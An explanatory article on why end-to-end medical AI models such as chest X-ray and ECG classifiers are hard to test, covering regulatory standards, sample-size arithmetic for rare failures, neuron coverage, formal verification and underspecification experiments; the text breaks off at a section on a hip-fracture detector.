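# Testability and unexpected failure of end-to-end models in safety-critical health care

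## What end-to-end training is and how medical software is normally tested

An end-to-end model in health care is a computer model that turns raw medical data, such as an X-ray, a heart trace or a patient's record, directly into a medical output, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a written note. Engineers fit the whole model at once to a large collection of past examples, and any intermediate steps it has come from that fitting rather than from the engineers' design. Such models often do well in tests and then make errors in hospitals that the tests did not reveal. This is partly because several of the checks manufacturers normally run on medical software depend on intermediate steps that somebody has written down.

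### From pixels to a flag

Annalise Enterprise, from the Australian company Annalise-AI, is a typical case. It checks adult chest X-rays for five findings, including pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung), and moves suspicious studies up clinicians' reading worklist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for sale in April 2025. According to the clearance summary (FDA, 2025), the product uses a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images. The company trained it on more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies that radiologists had labelled for the findings.

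A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The first layer of a typical convolutional network holds a set of small filters, each a square of perhaps three by three numbers called weights. The software lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each brightness value by the corresponding weight, and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. It then shifts the filter and repeats. The next layer applies its own filters to the resulting grids, and so on, often through dozens of layers. The last layer produces a single number, z, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a preset threshold, called the operating point, the software flags the study. Otherwise the study keeps its place in the queue.

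All the medical content is in the weights, which no person chooses. They start at random values. The software computes a score for a labelled image and measures the error, usually as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If the radiologists marked a pneumothorax, the error is 0.51 for a score of 0.6 and 3.0 for a score of 0.05. The software then uses calculus to find how a small change in each weight would change the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many passes over the training images, the scores mostly agree with the labels. The training is called end-to-end because the correction runs from the final label back to the first filter. No one specifies what the edge of a lung is, or that the software should find one.

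### Staged designs and why developers left them

An engineer could also build a pneumothorax detector in stages. One program would outline the chest wall, another would trace the edge of the lung, a third would measure the gap between them in millimetres, and a rule would flag the film if the gap exceeded a set width. Any of these parts might be a model trained on data. The design would still be staged, because the results passed between the parts have a defined meaning, so a tester can check each result separately. For example, a radiologist could trace the lung edge by hand on 200 films and compare those tracings with the program's.

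Electrocardiogram (ECG) software includes examples of both approaches. Older programs locate the waves of each heartbeat, measure their durations and the intervals between them, and classify the rhythm from those measurements. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification*, reviewed the 41 ranked entries to a 2020 competition to recognise 27 diagnoses from ECG recordings. About 80% of the entries were end-to-end.

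End-to-end training is attractive partly because nobody has to design and tune the measurements by hand. It may also improve accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that developers of a staged system optimise each part for its own sub-task, which may not be what the final answer needs, and that an error in an early part carries into every later one. End-to-end training adjusts every part to improve the final answer. All of the competition's top ten teams used it, although their advantage over the other teams could have been due to chance (p = 0.139). A drawback, according to Hong and colleagues, is that no one can quantify how well each part of an end-to-end model performs, so developers have little to guide them in improving it.

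The two designs are not always easy to tell apart. About 95% of the teams processed the signal before it reached their model, by filtering out noise, resampling, or cutting recordings to a fixed length, so most of the "end-to-end" entries did not start from raw data. It seems reasonable to count them as end-to-end anyway, because resampling a trace involves no decision about the patient. A system that uses a separate program to crop an X-ray to the lungs is harder to classify. A tester can check whether the crop cut off part of a lung, but the classifier still goes from cropped image to diagnosis in a single step.

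Outside imaging and cardiology, hospitals use similar models on patient records. One example is Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) discusses the extra work it brought to nurses. Speech recognisers turn dictated recordings straight into text, and language models draft clinical notes or replies to patients from other text. Products often chain these models together. When a speech recogniser feeds a language model, a person can test the first step by comparing the transcript with the recording. A single model that went from audio to finished note would produce no intermediate transcript to check.

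### How manufacturers verify conventional software

Makers of conventional medical software start by working out how the product could hurt someone, before anyone writes code. The standard for this is ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which distinguishes a hazard (a potential source of harm), a hazardous situation (people exposed to the hazard) and the harm itself. For an infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a vein at a set rate, the hazard might be an excessive flow of an opioid, the hazardous situation a patient connected to the pump, and the harm a patient who stops breathing. The manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of the harm, adds controls such as a hard limit on the rate, and then judges the remaining risk. ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk but requires each manufacturer to set its own objective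 criteria.

For the software itself, manufacturers use another standard, IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended once, in 2015. A second edition may not appear until 2029, according to the Johner Institute, which follows the drafting committee's work. IEC 62304 covers, in order, requirements, architecture, detailed design, the coding and verification of "units" (the smallest pieces of the program), tests of units working together, and tests of the assembled system.

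A written requirement for the pump might be that the alarm sounds within two seconds when the reservoir holds less than 5 millilitres. The unit that converts millilitres per hour into motor steps has a requirement too, and a tester can work out the right answer on paper before running it. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance that the agency still posts, treats this predefined expected result as an essential element of any test case. Unit tests exercise functions that are invisible from outside the finished product. Integration tests cover the data that pass between units, and system tests cover the product as a whole. Engineers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and that code to the test that checks it. They measure coverage as well, for instance whether the tests have taken every branch of the program at least once.

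FDA guidance states that in most cases "software testing by itself is not sufficient to establish confidence" in a program's fitness for use, because nobody can try every input. People also have to read the code, review the design and control changes. The conventional software that trained models are compared with still fails despite these checks. The FDA attributed 242 of the 3,140 device recalls it analysed from 1992 to 1998 to software failures, and in 192 of the 242, a change made after the software's first release had introduced the defect. But when a pump malfunctions, an engineer can usually find the faulty line of code and the requirement it violates.

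### What has no counterpart in a trained network

Much of the routine still applies to a product like Annalise Enterprise. Its maker can still analyse hazards, such as the network failing to flag a tension pneumothorax, a form that can kill quickly, and the study then waiting unread. One visible control is that the software never lowers a study's priority, though a missed study can still wait longer as flagged ones move ahead of it. In June 2026, ISO (2026) issued guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, excluding devices that use language models or generative AI. NSF's review, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), praises the guidance's 15-row table of hazards, harms and possible controls, but complains that the guidance lists things to worry about and rarely explains how much to worry or how to measure them.

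The ordinary code around the network, which reads image files and sends notifications, can have requirements and unit tests like any other program. Petersen and colleagues point out that manufacturers must also validate the machine-learning libraries they use for training, which many developers may not know. Moving a trained network onto the hardware where it will run can introduce further errors. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists wrongly represented weights, too little memory and reduced arithmetic precision. Conventional tests suit these faults well because the network's scores from before the move provide a right answer to test against.

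Engineers cannot unit test the parts of a trained network. They can run a single filter in the twelfth layer on any input and read the output, but no document specifies what that output should be, so they have nothing to compare it with. For the same reason, they cannot run integration tests between layers or trace requirements to code. A useful design review is also impossible, because a design document would have to explain why a particular weight is 0.137 and not 0.2. Car makers face the same difficulty. ISO 26262, the car-software standard that *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) examines, requires engineers to demonstrate that source code complies with its design specification, but trained weights have no design specification.

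Code coverage also breaks down because it becomes too easy to achieve. In an ordinary convolutional network, every image goes through the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so a tester can execute nearly every line of the program with a handful of X-rays and learn almost nothing. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, conclude that the existing code-coverage criteria "cannot realistically be applied to machine learning". They offer substitutes based on the network's structure, including criteria that use the values individual neurons take during a test.

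In a learned component, a set of training examples takes the place of the written functional specification that a conventional component has, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The examples are always an incomplete specification, because no one can collect one for every possible input. Mathematical proofs of correct behaviour exist only for narrow properties and do not scale to large networks. The National Academies conclude that verification therefore relies on testing, which the FDA's 2002 guidance judged insufficient by itself.

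Learning of any kind leaves the inside of a component unspecified. A staged detector with a learned lung-outlining part has the same unreadable weights within that part, but its manufacturer can still set and test a requirement for the part's output, for example that the outline must lie within 3 millimetres of a radiologist's on 95% of films. End-to-end training removes these boundaries between parts, so the only medical requirement left is on the final output, and it is usually a statistical one. For example, Qure.ai, an Indian company, set an acceptance criterion of an AUC above 0.95 for qXR-PTX-PE, its product for flagging chest X-rays, according to the summary published by the FDA (2023).

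### Measuring a model from the outside

To see what such a figure means, suppose a hospital runs a pneumothorax detector on 1,000 X-rays for which radiologists have already determined the correct answer. The counts below are invented.

| Invented counts | 100 X-rays with pneumothorax | 900 X-rays without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating point 0.30: flagged | 95 | 54 |
| Operating point 0.30: not flagged | 5 | 846 |
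| Operating point 0.40: flagged | 91 | 30 |
| Operating point 0.40: not flagged | 9 | 870 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%, at the lower operating point. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 846 of 900, or 94%. Raising the operating point to 0.40 lowers sensitivity to 91% and raises specificity to about 97%. The real figures for Annalise Enterprise show the same trade-off. Between operating points of 0.200 and 0.400, its sensitivity for pneumothorax falls from 97.1% to 90.7% and its specificity rises from 88.2% to 96.7%.

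A radiologist can't judge how far to trust a flag from sensitivity and specificity alone, because that also depends on how common the disease is. At the 0.30 threshold in the table, 95 of 149 flags are correct. If only 10 in 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, the same sensitivity and specificity would give nine or ten correct flags and about 59 false ones.

The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on an operating point. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one diseased and one healthy X-ray, in which the diseased X-ray gets the higher score. The 100 diseased and 900 healthy X-rays make 90,000 pairs, so an AUC of 0.98 means that the diseased X-ray scores higher in 88,200 of them. A model that scored at random would get 0.5. Annalise Enterprise reached 0.984 for pneumothorax on test data that the company had kept separate from its training data. Across all five findings, the test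 used 3,252 cases from four US hospital networks.

The source of the test cases matters as much as the score. In a held-out test, developers set aside cases from the same source as the training data. External validation uses cases from another hospital, country or machine. Qure.ai used external validation: 74% of its training data came from India and 3.9% from the United States, and it tested its product on X-rays from US hospitals that had contributed no training data. The product flagged 190 of 201 pneumothoraces and left 397 of 412 other scans unflagged. Its sensitivity was 94.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 90.4% to 97.2%. That interval reflects only chance variation in a sample of 201. It applies only if future cases resemble those in the test, so it makes no allowance for a new type of scanner or an unfamiliar mix of patients.

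### Unexpected failure and safety-critical use

In the top half of the invented table, the model misses five patients with a pneumothorax. That is about the error rate expected from the test, and if the five films were faint and borderline, no radiologist would find the misses strange. But the table would look the same if all five films showed large, obvious pneumothoraces and came from the hospital's one portable scanner. In that case, at a second hospital that used only portable scanners, the model could repeatedly miss pneumothoraces that a junior doctor would catch.

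An unexpected failure here means an error that earlier testing gave no reason to expect, often on a case that a clinician would find easy. Petersen and colleagues' examples include a melanoma classifier whose output shifted with surgeons' ink marks on the skin, and a hip-fracture detector that depended mostly on facts about the patient and the hospital's routine, and hardly at all on the X-ray. Errors in a declared gap are different because users have been warned that they may occur. For example, the indications for Annalise Enterprise state that performance may differ for patients lying face down, and for free air in the abdomen that appears only on the left side.

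Engineers distinguish random faults, such as a worn-out part, from systematic faults, which have a definite cause in the design. Petersen and colleagues note that IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, treats software faults as systematic, which would make a trained model's errors systematic too, though the standard is not explicit about machine learning. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same image the same score every time, so running it again does not help, and an error on one patient is liable to recur in similar patients wherever that version is installed.

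Whether this endangers anyone depends on how the system is used. Berthier and colleagues call a system safety-critical if its failure could kill people, destroy valuable property or harm the environment, and they list medical devices among the traditional examples. According to HelpMeTest's *FDA Software Validation Testing*, manufacturers following IEC 62304 sort software into classes by the worst injury a failure could cause, and the top class, C, covers possible death or serious injury. When choosing a class, they must assume that the software will fail, with a probability of 1, so a high test score cannot justify a lower class.

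Whether a model is safety-critical depends on how it is used. A speech recogniser that garbles a number in the minutes of a staff meeting is a nuisance, but the same error in a dictated drug dose can kill. The risk from a chest X-ray detector depends on what happens to the studies it does not flag. If a clinician still reads all of them, a miss causes a delay, which for a tension pneumothorax may already be too long. If a hospital sent patients home because their studies were not flagged, nobody would be left to notice a miss. The indications for Annalise Enterprise exclude that second use, since its results are not intended to rule out a finding or to replace a clinician's assessment.

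## Mathematical and logical limits on testing a trained model

A hospital that wanted to leave chest X-rays unread when its model didn't flag them would first need good evidence that the model almost never misses a dangerous case. Nobody can unit test the inside of the network, so most of that evidence has to come from running the model on X-rays and checking its answers. That requires knowing the correct diagnoses, which are hard to obtain.

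### No written definition of pneumonia

An infusion pump's program has more possible inputs than anyone could list, but a tester can use one formula to calculate the correct motor speed for any of them. No one has such a formula for identifying pneumonia from the brightness values in a chest X-ray, and this limits testing more than the number of possible images does. Pneumonia usually appears as a whitish patch where fluid has filled the air spaces, but a tumour, a collapsed piece of lung or fluid from heart failure can look much the same, and early pneumonia may show almost nothing.

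The National Academies similarly point out that it isn't clear how anyone would specify that an image contains a car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difficulty to people writing safety requirements in terms of objects and the distances between them, while the network works on pixels.

In software testing, a test oracle is any method of deciding the right answer. For pneumonia, the oracle is a panel of radiologists, a CT scan, or the patient's progress over the following week. All of these take time or money, and all are sometimes wrong. If the radiologists misread 2% of films, a test of 30,000 films would contain about 600 wrong answers. Three real failures by the model would be very hard to pick out among the resulting disagreements.

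Written output is even harder to test, because two good discharge letters may not have a sentence in common. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) counts output as factually wrong if it contradicts authoritative sources or omits facts that a competent expert would consider necessary. This definition is sensible, but only an expert can apply it.

Testers can check some of a network's answers without labelling new images. The testing tools that Berthier and colleagues describe slightly alter an image that the network already classifies correctly, and count a changed answer as an error. This works only close to images that somebody has already labelled. Elsewhere, according to the National Academies, safety depends on the assumption that an input between training examples should get an answer between their labels. Some learning methods have trouble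 meeting this smoothness assumption.

### How many cases a rare failure takes

Suppose a tester does have a reliable oracle. Let p be the share of cases on which the model fails, and let the tester draw n cases at random. Each case goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, the tester needs a test long enough that a model failing at rate p would get through it without a failure at most 5% of the time:

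(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3.0, and for small p the bottom is close to −p. So the tester needs about 3/p cases, all free of failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
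| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure spoils the result. A test designed to tolerate one failure and still rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 47,400 cases. The FDA clearance of Annalise Enterprise was based on 3,252 cases. Even if those had been a random sample of patients and a particular kind of failure had never occurred among them, the test could have ruled out only rates above roughly 1 in 1,100.

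Rare diseases increase the number of patients a test needs. For a condition that affects 1 patient in 1,000, showing that the model misses fewer than 10% of cases requires 29 patients with the condition and no misses. A tester who doesn't select patients for the condition will need about 29,000 on average to find those 29, and about 38,000 to be 95% sure of finding them. The 10% target is also lenient, because a model that misses one in eleven patients with the condition would meet it.

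A tester who knows which condition to worry about can get around this by requesting 29 confirmed cases from a hospital archive instead of reading 29,000 films. But testers cannot request cases of a problem that nobody has thought of, or of a subgroup that the labels do not separate.

Testers can also actively search for failures. In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) trained a simulated car to brake for an obstacle on a road with a patch of different grip, then looked for starting conditions in which it failed. Over ten searches, random sampling took an average of 30,298 runs to find a failure, about twice the 15,000 runs used in training. Individual searches took between 518 and 131,188 runs. They also trained a second network, on data from the later part of training, to predict which starting conditions would cause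 failure. Testing only the conditions it rated most likely to fail cut the average to 24 runs, and sampling from a probability distribution fitted to past failures cut it to 6.

Those are huge reductions, and a similar method might work on medical images. It would take more work, because the simulator detects failures automatically, whereas each suspicious X-ray would need a radiologist or a scan to establish the correct answer. A search guided by past failures will also tend to find more of the same kind, and the number of runs it takes is little help in estimating how often patients would encounter the failure.

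### When test cases stop resembling patients

The 3/p rule assumes that future patients come from the same pool as the test cases. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on, often breaks that assumption. The National Academies say that training lowers the average error partly by allowing more mistakes on rare cases to reduce mistakes on common ones, so the error rate rises wherever those rare cases are more common. They describe this as a frequent problem when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is used at one with a very different mix of patients, such as veterans or people from rural areas.

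In a hypothetical example, a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary X-rays and on 10% of X-rays from patients who have had part of a lung removed. At the hospital that tests it, 1 patient in 200 has had that operation, and the overall failure rate is 0.15%. At a centre for chest surgery, 1 patient in 4 has had it, and the same model fails on 2.6% of X-rays, about 17 times as often. Testing more patients at the first hospital would only have given a more precise estimate of the 0.15% rate.

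Developers can add a novelty detector, a program that raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar, but the National Academies warn that these detectors are never perfect. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so the detector can miss a new kind of case that differs in some other respect. Developers also have to evaluate the detector on novelties they already have. According to the National Academies, nobody can check whether those resemble future novelties before the system is in use.

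The rule also assumes that the model stays the same, but a language model may change even if the product's maker does nothing. Zhou points out that suppliers periodically release new versions with different failure modes, which can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to its code. If a hospital collects 30,000 failure-free cases in March and the supplier replaces the model in April, those cases are evidence about a model the hospital no longer uses. Rerunning a few hundred old cases would catch a gross change, but not a new failure that affects 1 case in 10,000. Retraining raises the same problem, because a retrained model can match the old one's score and still make different errors (underspecification). Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same version can fail on a case it handled correctly in the test.

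Reusing a test set makes it more likely that a model that fails too often will pass. A model that fails on exactly 1 case in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 29,956 cases without a failure. If a company tries 20 such versions on the same test set, and their failures fall on different cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the company can limit each version's chance of passing to 0.25%, which requires about 60,000 cases and is feasible for some products. But this correction works only if the company fixed the 20 versions in advance. If developers look at the failures and adjust the next version to avoid them, the test cases have become training data and the company needs new ones.

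### Counting neurons

Since nobody can try every image, it would help to know when testing has exercised enough of the network. Ordinary code coverage cannot show this, so researchers have looked for measures based on neurons, the values that each layer computes.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) traces neuron coverage to DeepXplore, a 2017 tool. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose values exceed a set threshold for at least one test image. Some later measures divide each neuron's range into sections and count the sections that the tests reach. Others compare the pattern of neuron values with the patterns that training images produced.

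Neural Coverage, a measure from 2023, drops the threshold and uses the spread of each neuron's values instead. Kim and colleagues show that this score can go down when a tester adds cases. If two images give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more images, with values of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers proposed skipping any image that lowers the score, but then the order matters. The final variance is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 images come first, and 100 if the +10 and −10 images do. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order alone could lower the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so it gives a tester no point at which to stop.

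Better mathematics could probably fix those flaws. A more serious problem is that test sets with high coverage do not reliably find more faults. *Revisiting* examines only one measure, but *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven measures across six model-dataset combinations and five test set sizes, 210 configurations in all. It concluded that coverage metrics "are not a good indicator of fault detection".

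*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment with a measure inspired by MC/DC, a coverage rule that aircraft and car software standards require. The researchers built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, with varying shares of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network. A useful measure should have scored higher on sets with more adversarial images, but this one tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.54. The experiment used only one network and one collection of small everyday photographs, and adversarial images are only a stand-in for the faults that matter in a hospital. Even so, there seems little reason to rely on the measure for X-rays.

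In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier comparison between coverage-guided test generation and methods that use calculus to find the most damaging change to an image. The coverage-guided methods were less effective, but retraining with the calculus-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided ones had found, which suggests that the two find different problems. Kim and colleagues also mention a measure that ignores neurons. It reduces each image to a short list of features and counts which combinations of features the tests include. This measure correlates strongly with fault detection, so variety in the inputs may be a better thing to count than neuron coverage.

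### What a proof about a network can cover

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property on every input in a defined set, without relying on sampling. For neural networks, the usual property is local robustness, which means that every image differing from a given image x by no more than a small amount ε in any pixel gets the same answer as x.

One way to prove this is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, a filter with weights 2 and −1 over two pixels with brightness 0.60 and 0.30 outputs 0.90. If each pixel may change by up to 0.01, the lowest possible output is 2 × 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.87 and the highest is 2 × 0.61 − 0.29 = 0.93. The verifier passes this range to the next layer, and so on to the final score. If even the lowest possible score reaches the operating point, no permitted change can remove the flag. If the range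 straddles the operating point, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries each one. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer and the pieces multiply, so the computation required grows steeply with the size of the network.

Zheng and colleagues consider such proofs feasible for networks of the size used for control and perception in cars and drones, and they cite a verified emergency braking system. They still see severe problems in scaling the proofs to large general-purpose models. Often, too, the network does not have the property to be proved. The National Academies report that on RobustBench, a public benchmark, networks have not achieved much more than 70% accuracy when an attacker can alter the images.

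A robustness proof does not show that the original answer was right. If a model wrongly fails to flag an X-ray, the proof guarantees that it will also fail to flag every near-copy. The proof also does not cover the next patient's X-ray, which differs in almost every pixel because the body, posture and exposure are different.

More robustness isn't always better, either. A small pneumothorax may show up only as a thin line at the edge of the lung. If a proof covered changes large enough to draw or erase that line, it would prove that the model cannot detect the disease. So ε has to be too small for any change within it to add or remove signs of disease, and choosing it takes some of the medical knowledge that nobody has managed to write down.

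### Cheaper proofs and the missing specification

Proofs about ordinary software began to take much less effort in 2026. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), the company's language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years; verifying the small operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of a particular processor type and operating system. They address whether a program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error.

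An engineer can state that target in one sentence that serves for all 123 libraries, but no comparable sentence exists for "flags every pneumonia". Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification and modelling the system become the bottleneck. Their employer, Runtime Verification, works in this field and has an interest in saying so, but diagnosis looks like an extreme case of what they describe.

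Zheng and colleagues think language models can draft candidate specifications from regulations, manuals and accident reports, provided that someone checks each draft independently, since a plausible specification may still be wrong. For a traffic rule, people can compare the draft with the text of the law. For pneumonia, the model could draw on textbook phrases such as "patchy opacity", but each phrase would then need its own definition in terms of pixels. The model could instead learn the definition from labelled X-rays, but the specification would then be a second trained model that needs testing as much as the first. So there is still no specification against which to prove a diagnosis correct, however easy proofs become.

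Easy proofs about the software around a learned component could still make medical products safer. A manufacturer could prove that the code that reads image files never crashes, or that the software never lowers a study's priority. In a staged pneumothorax detector, it could also prove that the final rule flags every film on which the measured gap exceeds the set width. It could not prove that a learned component had traced the edge of the lung correctly. An end-to-end model produces no gap measurement, so even the proof about the final rule would be impossible. Zheng and colleagues recommend exposing intermediate results and proving what can be proved about the parts for which people can define correct behavior.

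### Drugs and doctors

Medicine already relies on much that nobody can specify. Regulators approve drugs based on trials, sometimes with little idea of how the drugs work. Medical boards license radiologists by examination, though no radiologist can write down a complete rule for recognising pneumonia. If statistical evidence is enough for drugs and doctors, it seems arbitrary to demand more of a model.

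This reply succeeds against the arguments from the missing specification and the failure of coverage measures. Those arguments show only that one kind of assurance is unavailable, not that a model is unsafe, and doctors have always practised without that assurance. On sample size, a fixed model even has an advantage, because a single test applies to every copy. No radiologist sits an examination of 30,000 films, and if one did, the result would apply to that radiologist alone. The same arithmetic also applies to drug trials. If a certain side effect never appears in a trial of 3,000 patients, the trial can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, which is one reason why regulators keep collecting reports after a drug is on sale.

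A test score is weaker evidence about untested cases for a network than for a doctor. Examiners can test a radiologist on only a hundred films because they know from long experience which human skills go together. A radiologist who spots faint pneumothoraces, for example, will almost certainly spot large ones. Nobody has good grounds for assuming that about a network, and many of the failures that surprise hospitals are on cases a clinician would find easy. A radiologist can also ask for another view or call a colleague when a film is baffling, whereas a simple classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for any image of the right size, even one that isn't an X-ray.

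Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose that any reader, human or machine, has a 1% chance of some serious blind spot. Among 100 hospitals with a different radiologist in each, about one hospital will have the problem. If all 100 install the same model, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number of affected hospitals is the same, but sharing a model makes it far more likely that many are affected at once. If two radiologists each miss 5% of cases independently, both miss the same case only 0.25% of the time, so a second opinion catches most of the first radiologist's misses. A second run of the same fixed model catches none, because it repeats the first run's mistakes. Real radiologists are not fully independent, since they learn from similar textbooks and find many of the same images hard, so the true gap is smaller than in these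 examples.

Drugs are the closer comparison. A drug that harms people with a particular gene does so in every hospital that prescribes it, and a trial can easily include too few of those people to reveal the harm. If statistics are accepted as proof for a model, as they are for a drug, someone therefore has to keep counting failures across hospitals after the model is sold. Suppose 100 hospitals each run 20,000 chest X-rays a year through the same model, and it fails badly on 1 in 10,000. There would be about 200 failures a year, but an average of only two per hospital, where staff could easily mistake them for bad luck.

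## Experiments that retrain a model or expose its shortcuts

All 100 hospitals in that example use the same weights, which came from one training run. A second run from different random numbers would have produced different weights but could have reached the same test score. Researchers have measured the effect by training a model several times and comparing the results on unfamiliar cases. Others have looked for shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but have no medical connection with it. One example is the style of the "L" or "R" marker that a technician places beside the patient.

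### Two measurements that always agree

Suppose a model grades pneumonia from 0 to 10 with the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures how much of the lung looks white on the scan and x₂ is a scanner setting. The correct grade is always x₁. At the training hospital, technicians turn the setting up for sicker patients, so x₂ equals x₁ for every patient. The formula reduces to (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training data perfectly.

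The starting weights determine which pair the training returns. If the software minimises the squared error, it adjusts each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. The two inputs are equal, so both weights move by the same amount and the gap between them stays constant. For example, weights that start at 0.3 and 0.1 end at 0.6 and 0.4, while weights that start at 0.1 and 0.5 end at 0.3 and 0.7.

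Suppose a patient at another hospital has an x₁ of 8, but technicians there leave the setting at 2. The correct grade is 8, but the model with weights 0.6 and 0.4 gives 5.6, and the model with weights 0.3 and 0.7 gives 3.8. No held-out test at the training hospital could have distinguished the two models, and more patients from there would not have helped, however many were added.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification, meaning that one training procedure can return many models that score equally well in a held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. They found a real case in genetics much like the invented one. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so a variant that affects health and a harmless neighbour are nearly interchangeable as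 predictors. The researchers built 1,000 linear formulas to predict the pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from the same clusters. The formulas did about equally well on British participants. Their accuracy varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and a formula's rank among the British only weakly predicted its rank among the others (correlation 0.135). A linear formula has no hidden layers, so underspecification isn't limited to end-to-end training.

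### Ten copies of an eye model

The best-known medical experiment in the same paper used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. D'Amour and colleagues took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on retinal images from the United States and India. They did this ten times, changing only the random starting values for the further training. They then compared the ten versions on 3,712 images from the standard test and 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

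The AUCs of the ten copies varied more on the new camera. Scores on a small test set vary more by chance, so the researchers compared the two spreads with a test that allows for sample size (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007).

They also checked calibration. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 30% of the patients assigned a 30% risk have the disease. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera that referred everyone above a 30% risk could refer different numbers of patients depending on which copy it used. This is decent evidence that the copies differ, but it comes from one camera type and 287 images, and a p-value doesn't measure how many patients would get a wrong result.

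The evidence from a skin-condition model is weaker. The researchers again trained ten copies and compared their accuracy within each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). They then shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the spread again to see how much variation to expect by chance. Only type IV stood out, with p = 0.03 on 798 images. Types II, III and V gave p-values of 0.29, 0.54 and 0.42. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by luck is about 11%. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

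### Fifteen copies of a kidney model

D'Amour and colleagues used hospital records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to train and test a model that predicts acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). Every six hours, the model estimates whether a patient will develop the injury in the next 48 hours. They trained 15 copies, using five random starts for each of three variants of the network. On the standard test, the copies scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a precision-recall measure adjusted for how common the injury is.

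Most patients have their blood taken in a routine morning round. Staff order extra tests at other hours for patients they want to watch more closely, so the time of a blood test partly reflects what they already suspect. To test whether the copies relied on this timing, the researchers shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that doctors don't need to diagnose kidney injury. Performance fell and varied more between copies. The alterations changed one copy's risk estimates far more than those of another that differed only in its random start. They also pushed some estimates across the alarm threshold, mostly for different patients or at different times in the two copies.

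Some of the drop may be legitimate, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed blood tests carry medical information. But a model the researchers trained without the time stamps did just as well on the standard test, so good performance didn't require them. How heavily each copy of the model relied on the time stamps depended partly on chance during training.

Someone who trains a model only once sees none of this variation. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) compares three ways of training a breast ultrasound model, with one run of each. It acknowledges that its figures are a single sample from a range of possible outcomes and recommends at least five runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence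 medical imaging researchers need to call one model better than another once they account for this variation.

### The hip-fracture detector

In these experiments, different copies of the model relied on different features. In many shortcut experiments, the wrong feature predicts the label in the training data, so training pushes every copy to use it.

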